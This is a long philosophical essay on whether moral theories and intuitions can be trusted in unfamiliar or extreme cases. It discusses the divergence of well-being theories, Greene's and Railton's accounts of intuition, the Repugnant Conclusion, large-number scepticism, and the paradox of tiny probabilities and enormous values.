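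For two theories to disagree at the extremes, the heavy tail must be in the part they don't share. If it were in the shared part, supporters of both theories would choose nearly the same option.

The correlation can also fail outside the familiar range. Let x be the amount of something both theories favour, such as health, and let y be the amount of something the first favours and the second opposes. An option then scores x + y on the first theory and x − y on the second. If x and y are independent and the standard deviation of x is about 4.4 times that of y, the correlation is again 0.9. If a new technology then lets people push y as high as 100 or as low as −100, while x still can't exceed 5, the best option on the first theory scores 105 on that theory and −95 on the second. This case resembles Alexander's train lines more closely than the oval cloud does.

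Theories of well-being may agree on ordinary cases but disagree at the extremes. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the "Better Futures" series from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) discuss three of them. Hedonism says that well-being depends on how good or bad one's experiences feel. Preference-satisfactionism says that it depends on getting what one wants. The objective list view says that goods such as knowledge and friendship also matter. Today, all three imply that we should give people money, education and health care, since these help with almost everything. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might create beings who live in bliss without knowledge or friends, or who have everything they want but few pleasant experiences, and the three theories could disagree about how well off these beings are.

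### Searching for the best possible future

In ordinary life, people choose between a few options, most of them close to how things already are. Someone looking for the best possible future considers a vast number of options and picks the one that scores highest on one theory. In the heavy-tailed example, a person choosing between ten options has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing one with a private score of 100 on the first theory, and could make thousands of decisions without noticing any serious conflict between the two theories. Someone choosing from a million options will almost certainly find such an option and choose it.

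Suppose one theory scores outcomes by x + y and another by x − y, where x is people's health. While people are still short of health, supporters of both theories will work to improve it. Once x reaches its limit, only a change in y can raise either score, and the two groups want to change y in opposite directions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes two lists of improvements that begin with the same items, such as curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but have no later items in common. It also compares moral reflection to walking. If people start together and each walk ten metres in any direction, they will still be close to each other, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles.

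*No Easy Eutopia* asks how much of the achievable value a future would contain if nobody made a serious effort to bring about the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two, and they call a future mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live in freedom and great happiness, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds.

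On a view like Period Independence, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, so this utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. Civilisation could reach about 20 billion galaxies, and even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of that future's value. If there is a low ceiling on how much value humanity can add, the utopia might be close to the best possible. Someone who accepts the low ceiling might also object to the larger future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a person should probably count good and bad things separately, in which case one solar system's worth of bad things, scattered over billions of galaxies, could cancel more than half of that future's value.

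Counting good and bad things together before applying the ceiling avoids this problem but causes another. If a million galaxies of good things were balanced by a million galaxies of bad ones, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding a single common-sense utopia would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on most plausible views only a narrow range of futures is mostly great. They also argue that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference, because humanity probably contributes so little of the total that value would still rise almost in proportion to its contribution.

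Views also disagree about what to do with each galaxy. A hedonist might think that lives full of friendship and achievement waste resources that could have supported blissful machines, while on the objective list view those machines might lack almost everything of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the value per unit of resources to have a heavy tail, with the best uses far better than nearly all others. They cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds very different from ours. Heavy tails also wouldn't make the theories disagree unless the theories favoured different uses of resources. The contrast between blissful machines and rich human lives is better evidence that they do.

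They also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that failing badly on one ruins the whole. In their model with five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, about 7 per cent of the 0.48 that one at the 99.9th percentile is worth. Much of this gap comes from multiplying the factors. If value were their average instead, the future at the 75th percentile would be worth about two-thirds as much as the one at the 99.9th.

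A narrow target need not be hard to hit. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but people build aeroplanes because they aim to. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised that to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments in the second essay. Advanced AI might help people reflect and correct their mistakes until they agree. Forethought doubts that this would be enough, because people would start from different values, reflect in different ways and might not want to act on the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement combined with bargaining between people who hold different views, though they warn that threats could cancel or reverse the gains. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill thinks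 the strongest argument against his approach is that it's unclear how much anyone can do to make the future better in this way.

One of Alexander's readers rejected the search and proposed keeping the world within the conditions in which ordinary morality works, extending them only gradually. According to many theories, this would avoid the worst outcomes. But the theories disagree about this proposal too, because if value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives, a civilisation that stayed small would give up nearly all the value it could have achieved.

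## Whether intuitions about unfamiliar cases and huge numbers are evidence

Several philosophers and psychologists argue that intuitions lose most of their value as evidence in unfamiliar cases. If people could judge such cases as reliably as they judge broken promises, philosophers could fit their theories to those judgments too and wouldn't need to extrapolate.

### Greene's argument from experience

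The psychologist Joshua Greene compares moral thinking to a digital camera. Its automatic settings are quick and work well for ordinary scenes, while its manual mode is slow and invites mistakes but can cope with strange ones. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2014) used this comparison in an argument that has roughly four steps:

1. A quick, automatic moral response is reliable only if trial and error has shaped it, whether through evolution, culture or a person's own life.
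2. For some moral problems, none of these has supplied enough relevant experience.
3. It would therefore be a "cognitive miracle" if our automatic responses to those problems were reliably good.
4. When we face such problems, we should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning.

Greene goes further and claims that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately make actions right or wrong. His argument requires the extra premise that automatic responses tend to produce judgements about duties and rights, while conscious reasoning tends to produce judgements about consequences. Critics dispute that premise, but one can reject it and still accept the four steps.

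The first step needs a qualification, because lack of experience with a case is a problem only if the case differs from familiar ones in some respect that matters to the judgement. Human vision developed among solid objects, yet people can easily follow a cartoon. Someone who learned from dogs and horses that cruelty to animals is wrong will probably be right about a newly discovered species.

It can also be hard to say whether a case is unfamiliar. In the Footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Greene suspects that this case is unfamiliar in his sense, even though everyone knows something about pushing, because violence against an innocent person is hardly ever the only way to save many others.

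The last step of Greene's argument is the weakest. Even if our intuitions about a case are unreliable, our reasoning about it may be no more reliable. Conscious reasoning needs a premise about what matters to reach a verdict, and that premise is usually a principle fitted to familiar cases. Applying such a principle to a trillion people is extrapolation. Greene's argument can therefore weaken the evidence from an intuition that conflicts with a theory in a remote case, but it gives the theory no new support there.

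Automatic judgements can also fail in more familiar cases. In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people rely on moral rules of thumb that usually work well but sometimes lead to mistakes. In one experiment he described, participants chose between two airbags. With the first, 2 per cent of drivers in serious accidents would die from the crash. With the second, 1 per cent would, and another 0.01 per cent would be killed by the airbag itself. Most participants chose the first, although it nearly doubled the risk of death. They seem to have followed a rule against accepting harm from something that is supposed to protect them. Sunstein suspected that many intuitions about philosophers' exotic cases come from such rules, applied where the usual reasons for them are absent.

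### What intuitions learn from

The philosopher Peter Railton (2014) replied that intuitions can be much more intelligent than this suggests. He described a defence lawyer who has strong evidence but slowly comes to feel that she is losing the jury. She abandons her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on years of experience that she could not have put into words, rather than on reflex or explicit reasoning. Humans and other mammals share flexible systems for this kind of learning, and Railton thinks these systems shape moral intuitions too.

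Railton also defended people who condemn a brother and sister for having sex once, in secret and with contraception, even when they can't explain what is wrong with it. No harm results in the story, but Railton points out that the pair took a grave risk with their relationship. Those who object may have noticed this danger without being able to name it.

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) accepts most of this but says that good intuitions need good data and good training. Good data means a range of past cases that represents the problems one will face later. Someone who has learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not when ice fishing in Manitoba. Good training means feedback that rewards what one values. A person who grows up in a prejudiced community gets plenty of feedback, but much of it rewards prejudice.

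Greene's main example of a failed intuition comes from experiments on rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then remove it, feed it until it is full, and put it back, and under some conditions it keeps pressing. It has attached a positive value to pressing the lever but has no representation of what pressing is for. Computer scientists call this model-free learning. In model-based learning, an animal builds a map of which actions lead to which results, so it could work out that pressing the lever was now pointless.

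Greene imagines a rat philosopher who says he presses a lever out of duty. Another rat feels the same urge but notices that pressing does nobody any good, and stops. Greene thinks our horror at pushing the man off the footbridge is like that urge. Violence nearly always does more harm than good, so we have learned to feel that it is bad in itself, and we still feel this when someone stipulates that pushing him would kill one person and save five. A learning system can be very flexible while it forms a response, but the response may be inflexible by the time we use it.

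Railton describes a case that makes people's horror at pushing someone to their death seem less automatic. A terrorist with a bomb is about to board a bus, and someone can save the passengers only by pushing an innocent person into him, which will kill both. Railton has asked people about the case informally, and most approve of the push. If a simple aversion to deadly pushing caused the usual verdict that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, we would expect people to disapprove here too. Greene answers that people may still feel the aversion in this case but override it more easily. That is possible, but it makes his explanation harder to test.

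The two hardly disagree about unfamiliar cases. Railton grants that unrepresentative experience will produce unrepresentative responses. However well people learn, nobody has experienced a population of many trillions.

### Exotic cases and trained philosophers

Professional philosophers might be an exception, since they spend years thinking about strange cases. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery denied that this makes their judgements reliable. Kauppinen reports in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that Machery trusts people's judgements about ordinary cases but would suspend judgement about philosophical ones, for three reasons. The cases are so unusual that everyday rules of thumb fail and people have to guess at missing details. The cases also separate features that normally occur together, such as violence and doing more harm than good. Finally, people find it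 hard to ignore details that are only decoration.

Experiments on philosophers give Machery some support. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had them rate how bad it is to push the man in Footbridge and how bad it is to act in Switch, where a bystander diverts the trolley from five people to a side track, killing one. The two acts were rated equally bad by 54 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first and 73 per cent of those who saw Footbridge first. In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked for considered answers and made participants wait 15 seconds before responding to each case. The order still mattered, though the figures fell to 23 per cent when Switch came first and 39 per cent when Footbridge came first. In another study, 32 per cent of ethicists accepted pushing the man if they saw Footbridge first, but 55 per cent accepted it if they first saw a complicated case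 with six options.

Kauppinen thinks these results show little about how philosophers work in practice. Someone filling in an anonymous survey doesn't know what depends on the answer, whereas a philosopher normally considers a case to test a particular principle, and compares it with similar cases that differ in only one respect. Kauppinen also thinks the order effect occurs because seeing Footbridge first makes the reason not to harm people more prominent. This changes weak intuitions, such as the one that it is all right to divert the trolley, but hardly changes strong ones, such as the one against pushing. Philosophers already give weak intuitions less weight. Jeff McMahan, for instance, refused to base his theory of self-defence on a case about a careful driver who is about to kill a pedestrian in a freak accident, because most people have only doubtful intuitions about it.

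Kauppinen's last defence is that philosophers correct each other. If someone has been misled by seeing Footbridge first, colleagues who came to the cases in a different order will object. This is a good answer to order effects, because they push different people in different directions, but it doesn't help with errors that everyone shares. If no philosopher can imagine a billion people, discussion among them will not reveal what they are all missing. Kauppinen concedes that ethicists get no clear feedback when they misclassify an action, and he doubts that their skill can be tested without relying on the tester's own judgement. A tester who shares the ethicists' errors would not detect them.

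Trolley cases are also closer to ordinary life than many of the cases to which philosophers extrapolate, because they involve a few human beings and deaths of a kind everyone understands. Greene's explanation applies best to judgements about actions, since his rats attach value to pressing a lever. But someone can judge which of two enormous populations is better without imagining anyone doing anything. Critics of intuitions about such populations therefore rely mostly on an argument about the numbers instead.

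### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known dispute about large numbers concerns the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons*. According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this because it ranks populations by the sum of their well-being. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total of a trillion, so more than a trillion people at level 1 have a larger total.

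Many philosophers count this implication as strong evidence against the total view, but it also follows from premises that have little to do with adding up well-being. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) compares three worlds.

| World | People | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
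| Z | the same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has more well-being in total, a higher average and no inequality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Anyone who rejects this result must reject one of the two comparisons or deny that "better than" is transitive.

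Huemer thinks we should give up the intuition against the conclusion. It is a single intuition that conflicts with several plausible principles, and he names four things that may distort it. People may ask which world they would prefer to live in, as they might with the two hells. They can't grasp very large numbers. They tend to treat very small amounts as nothing, even when many of them add up to a lot. And they may picture a life barely worth living as a miserable one. Parfit (2016) describes the second as the claim that we fail to realise how much value many billions of such lives could contain.

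Some other arguments for the conclusion are less secure. One starts from the premise that for any population, some much larger population with a slightly lower quality of life would be better. Repeating this step is supposed to lead eventually to lives barely worth living. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that such arguments are sometimes invalid. For example, if quality starts at 100 and falls by 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, it approaches 50 but never reaches it. The comparison of A, A+ and Z takes only two steps, so it avoids this problem.

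Torbjörn Tännsjö dismisses the intuition for a different reason. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) claims that we may use the intuition against total views only if every instance of the conclusion seems repugnant, and that some instances don't. This requirement is too strict, because a theory is false if any of its implications is false, however plausible the others seem. But if instances with the same structure produce different reactions, the reactions probably depend partly on something other than the structure.

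### Numbers nobody can picture

Large-number scepticism is the view that we should not trust intuitions about cases with very large numbers. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome supported it with a comparison to bridge building. People who built small bridges could judge a log by eye because they had long experience of wood and stone. When they began to span broad rivers with steel and concrete, their intuitions failed and they needed engineering theory. Broome thinks that, likewise, nobody has an intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, and even the best philosophers must rely on theory at that scale.

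The comparison with engineering is a good reason to distrust intuitions about unfamiliar cases, but a weaker reason to trust moral theories about them. Engineers can test steel in a laboratory, and a bridge's collapse can expose a mistake in its design, but moral theorists have no such tests for a population of a trillion. If they fitted their theory to small populations, they are more like a builder who applies a formula for logs to steel.

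The size of the numbers may not be what makes the Repugnant Conclusion seem wrong. Jacobsson (2019), in *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, suggests that Broome's approach would struggle to defend total utilitarianism against versions with smaller numbers. If we divide the populations of Huemer's worlds by ten thousand, A has 100 people with excellent lives and Z has 10,000 people, the population of a small town, with lives barely worth living. If someone still finds Z worse, the reason can't be that 10,000 people are too many to imagine.

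Gustafsson's diagnosis in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion* (2022) also covers the small town. According to Jacobsson, Gustafsson blames extreme trade-offs, in which a great deal for each of a few people is weighed against very little for each of many, not the large numbers themselves. This fits Huemer's point about small amounts. But people can sometimes handle such trade-offs well. Most would agree that a shop that overcharges a million customers by a penny each has taken £10,000, and that this is worse than stealing £50 from one of them. Money gives them a common unit, which they lack when they compare excellent lives with barely good ones.

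The psychological evidence mostly concerns scope insensitivity, the tendency of people's valuations to respond too little to the number of lives or goods at stake. *Insensitivity to the value of human life* (Fetherstonhaugh et al., 1997) reports three studies of it. In the first two, people judged saving a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall, as in the refugee camp experiment. In the third, participants said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000, about eleven times as many, for one that killed 290,000.

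Emotions can be even less responsive to numbers. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes an experiment in which people who learned of 10,000 victims felt no different from people who learned of five. Others, asked to predict their feelings, expected to be sadder if more people had died. So people may know which event is worse even when their feelings don't track the numbers.

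### Hangnails for torture

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, set out the sceptics' argument and tried to answer it without claiming that anyone can picture a billion things. He used a claim he called Hangnails for Torture, which says that for any excruciating torture of one person lasting at least two years, some number of mild, minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, would be worse. Many people have a strong intuition that no number of these pains would be worse than the torture.

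Pummer presents the sceptics' argument as having two premises. We can't imagine very large numbers in the relevant way, and our intuitions about this case are reliable only if we can. The sceptics can still accept some claims about large numbers. Everyone can see that seven billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000, because other things are equal and more pain is worse. But the torture case requires weighing a difference in intensity against a difference in number.

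Pummer grants the first premise, then asks what we would think if we could imagine any number of hangnail pains. He estimates the answer from cases we can imagine. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, so a person whose hangnail hurts for a whole year suffers about 525,000 one-minute pains. We can picture such a year, and we can picture 16 people each having one. Two years of torture seems worse than four years of hangnail pain, and also worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of it. Many people feel no less sure at 128 years than at four. Spreading the pains over separate people, one each, would make them seem no worse.

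The argument is that if we would judge some number of hangnails worse than the torture, our confidence that the torture is worse would fall as we approached that number. Our confidence doesn't fall. So if we could imagine any number of hangnails, we would still judge the torture worse, and this gives us a reason to believe that it is. When some people do become less sure, Pummer suggests that they may be noticing only that more hangnails are worse than fewer, which is true but doesn't imply that adding hangnails brings them closer to being as bad as the torture.

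Pummer also considers an argument from the other direction. Someone might judge that 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture, and then agree that 20,000 are worse than two seconds and 30,000 worse than three. If their confidence never fell, they would conclude that enough hangnails are worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, well before the numbers become unimaginable.

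The second argument can be used to test the first. Suppose pains add up, and one second of torture is exactly as bad as 10,000 minutes of a hangnail. Two years of torture last about 63 million seconds, so it would take about 630 billion minutes of a hangnail, or 1.2 million years, to equal them. Four years of a hangnail would be 0.0003 per cent as bad as the torture, and 128 years would be about 0.01 per cent as bad. Even someone convinced that pains add up would therefore have no reason to feel less sure that the torture is worse at 128 years than at four. If 50,000 people in a stadium each had a hangnail for a year, their combined pain would be only about 4 per cent as bad as the torture.

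Pummer's first premise is therefore doubtful. We would expect the judgements he collects if no number of hangnails were enough, but also if the required number were far outside the range he tested. The values of history under Period Independence and under a Capped Model were just as hard to tell apart after one century.

Someone who adds up harms can explain the loss of confidence in the second argument, which may seem better evidence against adding because it happens within the range people can imagine. An hour of torture is probably more than 3,600 times as bad as a second of it, since exhaustion and terror build up. If so, later seconds take more hangnails to outweigh than earlier ones, but enough hangnails would still outweigh the hour.

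### What remains of large-number scepticism

In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) responds to Broome and Huemer, and to the psychological arguments of Greene and the philosopher Adam Cureton. He considers four bodies of evidence and argues that none should convince us: what people say they would pay to protect different quantities of something, how their responses flatten as more lives are at stake, the limits of the brain's basic number systems, and people's stronger response to single victims.

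There is good reason to doubt the first kind of evidence. In surveys, people often say they would pay about the same amount to save a few thousand birds as to save many times more. But respondents have limited budgets and may be expressing general support for wildlife. Unlike people weighing hangnails against torture, respondents who see only one of the numbers don't compare two outcomes.

Flattening responses don't explain the intuition about torture very well either. Suppose that the hangnails feel only as bad as the square root of their number, and that the torture feels as bad as a million units. People would then think that a trillion hangnails were needed when a million would do. This number is far too high, but the intuition is that no number is high enough. Flattening could explain that only if the felt badness of the hangnails stopped growing, or approached a limit, before it reached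 that of the torture. The experiment with 10,000 victims suggests that feelings may stop growing, but it did not test moral judgements.

The brain's basic number systems track up to about four objects exactly and estimate larger quantities. If these limits discredited our intuitions, they would discredit intuitions about 40 people as well as 40 billion. We can still judge cases involving 40 people because we can count, compare and reason. A sceptic would have to explain why these methods stop working at some much larger number. *Why we should distrust the repugnant intuition* emphasises that we imagine extraordinarily large quantities inexactly. But a rough picture is good enough if the judgement would be the same for every number the picture might represent.

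To test whether the intuition depends on there being a single victim, one can change the case so that a thousand people are tortured and see whether the intuition remains. It is also uncertain whether people generally favour single identified victims. In a 2023 replication of a well-known donation experiment, with about 1,000 participants, Maier, Wong and Feldman found no sign that people favoured one identified victim over a larger group described only by statistics.

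Even if people misjudge these cases, they may err in the opposite direction. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* argues that people who are comfortable fail to grasp how bad extreme suffering is. It quotes the torture victim Jacobo Timerman, who described his pain as having no points of reference. Someone who underestimates both the number of hangnails and the badness of torture can't tell which mistake matters more. Similarly, Huemer suggests that people picture barely good lives as miserable, but they may also fail to appreciate how good the best lives are.

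A general rule against trusting intuitions about large numbers therefore isn't justified. Hell Two contains ten million people, but we judge it worse than Hell One for the simple reason that adding people in agony makes things worse. A narrower doubt remains about claims that no number could be enough. By imagining cases, we can hardly distinguish "no number" from "a number far larger than any we have considered", so our strong feeling that these claims are true is weak evidence for them, though it is no evidence against them. Similar doubts might apply to intuitions about tiny probabilities.

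### A hundred similar judgements

Philosophers often defend a doubtful intuition by constructing more cases that produce the same reaction. How much this helps depends on whether the errors in those reactions share a cause.

In Beckstead's example of the two compasses, every reading of the second compass contains two errors. One comes from the single reading of the first compass used to set it, and never changes. The other is fresh each time. Let s² be the variance of the total error, which is the square of its standard deviation. Let the shared part account for a fraction r of this variance. The correlation between any two errors is then also r. Averaging n readings divides the variance of the fresh part by n but does nothing to the shared part, so

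variance of the average error = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and a hundred readings reduce the variance to a hundredth of s². If r is 0.3, they reduce it only to 0.307s². The variance from n independent readings is s²/n, so the hundred correlated readings are equivalent to about three independent ones (1/0.307). The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Number of intuitions | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.9 |
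|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows the value of r for moral intuitions, and it must vary between groups of cases. The 25 trolley cases in Kamm's index have much in common, so if r is 0.3, they count as about three independent judgements. Pummer's six judgements differ only in the number of years, so whatever distorts one probably distorts them all. He says that his argument seems stronger the more numbers of hangnails one tries, but if r is 0.9, the six judgements together count as hardly more than one, and adding judgements about 256 and 512 years would make almost no difference.

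The same formula applies to agreement between people. If a thousand philosophers share an intuition because they share a culture and an evolutionary history, their agreement may provide only as much evidence as a few independent opinions. When the evidence is this weak, a theory's prior plausibility matters more.

Varying the kinds of cases helps far more than adding intuitions about the same kind. Suppose someone has five intuitions about trolleys and five about promises, that errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3, and that the two groups share no source of error. Together, the ten are worth about 4.5 independent intuitions, which is more than a hundred intuitions about trolleys alone would be worth.

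Correlated errors make comparisons between cases more reliable, because the shared error cancels. If two intuitions each have error variance s² and their errors have correlation r, the error in the difference between them has variance 2s²(1 − r), which is 2s² if the errors are independent but only 0.2s² if r is 0.9. This supports philosophers' practice of comparing cases that differ in only one respect. If people react differently to two nearly identical trolley cases, they are probably reacting to the feature that differs. But errors in how people react to that feature do not cancel. If we have an exaggerated horror of pushing, it will affect our intuition about Footbridge but not Switch, so comparing the two will measure the horror accurately without showing whether it is exaggerated.

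## How ordinary rules about risk behave at astronomical stakes

Most of the cases so far compared outcomes that were certain to happen. Real choices about the distant future are gambles. The rules people use for ranking gambles come from choices with moderate odds and modest prizes, so applying them to a tiny chance of an enormous outcome is also extrapolation.

### Expected value

Suppose a stallholder can rent a covered pitch and earn £100 in any weather, or an open one and earn £200 on a dry day but £20 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the open pitch has an expected value of 0.7 × £200 + 0.3 × £20, or £146. According to expected value theory, people should prefer the option with the higher expected value, which here is the open pitch. Someone who faces this choice every Saturday will average close to £146 by always taking the open pitch, so the rule is easy to justify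 here.

The same justification doesn't work for very long odds. Someone who took a gamble with a 1 in 22,000 chance of success every Saturday would win about once in 420 years. Decision theorists also derive closely related rules from general principles of consistent preference, but one of those principles is transitivity, which extreme gambles also give reason to doubt.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. It puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling the region would mean about 10¹⁴ fewer lives. If people could live as simulations on computers powered by the stars, each century of delay would mean about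 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care less about speed than about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Because the galaxies will last for billions of years, reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

These conclusions depend on counting every additional life in full, as Period Independence does. A percentage point is an ordinary probability, but expected value theory gives similar verdicts when the probability is too small for anyone to distinguish from zero. A one in 10³⁰ chance of securing 10³⁸ lives has an expected value of 10⁸ lives, so it is better, according to the theory, than saving ten million people for certain.

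*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor who can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria, or to one that studies how to compute with positronium. This form of matter will be common in the far future and might, if the universe has the right structure, support blissful minds for ever. The chance that the donation makes the difference could be one in 10¹⁰⁰. If value has no upper limit, expected value theory still favours the research, because infinitely many lives are at stake.

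### The devil's tickets

In chapter 6 of his dissertation, Beckstead argued that every rule has serious trouble with such gambles, including any rule we might adopt in place of expected value theory to avoid this verdict. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) developed the argument in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

A dying woman holds a ticket from God that is good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

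| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

(The dissertation prints the factor as 0.9999, which would leave a chance of 37 per cent after 10,000 trades. Its final figure of 0.000045 requires 0.999.)

Each trade looks excellent, since it raises the expected number of years almost tenfold. But a woman who accepts 10,000 of them has given up a guaranteed year of life for a 1 in 22,000 chance of living vastly longer, and will almost certainly die that night.

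Nobody could live for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the argument also works for other goods and with much smaller gains per trade. Suppose someone starts by saving one life for certain, and each trade raises the number of lives by only 1 per cent. After 10,000 trades, they have a 0.000045 chance of saving about 10⁴³ lives, roughly as many as Bostrom's supercluster could support over ten million years. Each trade still raises the expected number of lives saved by 0.9 per cent.

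Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three features:

- It is reckless if, for any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however small, there is some finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for certain.
- It is timid if, however strictly one defines a slight drop in probability, there is some finite payoff x and some slight drop from p to q such that no finite payoff with probability q is better than x with probability p.
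- It is non-transitive if it ranks some A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

To see why, suppose that a theory is not timid. Then, on some definition of a slight drop in probability, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for such a drop. Starting from a guaranteed payoff, one can build a series of gambles, each better than the one before, until the probability falls below any given positive level. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the guaranteed payoff, so the theory is reckless. Broome's warning about series that never reach their target does not apply to the devil's tickets, because multiplying by 0.999 enough times takes the chance below any positive number.

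In ordinary life, people can avoid all three features. *Summary*, Francis's short guide to the paradox, gives two everyday examples. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because a lottery ticket might win. People can avoid both mistakes because everyday payoffs vary so little. If the best possible outcome were only a thousand times better than the sure thing, the devil could offer just three trades that each multiplied the payoff by ten, and the last ticket would still have a 99.7 per cent chance of winning.

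The principles against timidity, recklessness and non-transitivity are each plausible at familiar stakes, but they cannot all be true if payoffs can grow without limit. A theory that covers extreme cases must give up at least one of them, and we could not learn which from more experience with everyday choices like shopping or playing the lottery.

### The costs of timidity

A theory can be timid for several reasons. Under expected value theory, it is timid exactly when the value of payoffs has an upper limit, as in a Capped Model. Other timid theories include so much risk aversion that further gains eventually count for almost nothing. Still others ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. His suggestion needs some revision, because even ten years of happy life could unfold in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability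 small enough to ignore.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule of ignoring tiny probabilities by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, up to a threshold probability, except to break ties. The repaired rule gives odd results near the threshold. If the probability of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold, the rule treats that chance as no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one life.

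A slight drop in the chance of something wonderful can affect an outcome that was unlikely in the first place, which weakens the defence of timidity that any such drop is a serious loss. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to adjust the machine so that, when triggered, it saves 10,000 lives in 99 per cent of cases and 999 in the rest. A second adjustment raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. Each further adjustment likewise multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After 1,000 adjustments, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. If a timid theory ranks this no higher than the original raffle, it must reject at least one adjustment that looks irresistible.

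Timid rankings can also depend on people nobody can affect. Suppose that, whatever we do, n people will exist in a distant galaxy with probability p. We can choose either a tiny chance q of creating n people here or a chance p of creating N people here, where N is a trillion times n and p is more than a trillion times q. The second option seems far better. But suppose that the first would succeed only if the distant people do not exist, and the second only if they do. Counting everyone, the first option gives a chance of p + q that n people exist, and the second a chance of p that n + N people exist. A timid theory implies that, in some case like this, the larger number can't make up for the slight drop in probability from p + q to p, so the second option is no better than the first, even though it has more than a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many people.

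This is probably the most serious problem with timidity about good things, because it does not depend on the reason for being timid. Timidity about suffering is even harder to accept. One of Beckstead's examples offers two options, each decided by a coin toss. Under the first, ten trillion people suffer for a year if the coin lands heads, and one person has an enjoyable day if it lands tails. Under the second, 10⁸⁰ people suffer if it lands heads, and one person has two enjoyable days if it lands tails. If ten trillion people's suffering is already close to the limit of how bad things can be, the additional suffering makes the outcome almost no worse, and the theory ranks the second option higher. Removing the limit on badness avoids this verdict but makes the theory reckless about suffering. It then implies that we should accept any amount of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of enough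 additional suffering.

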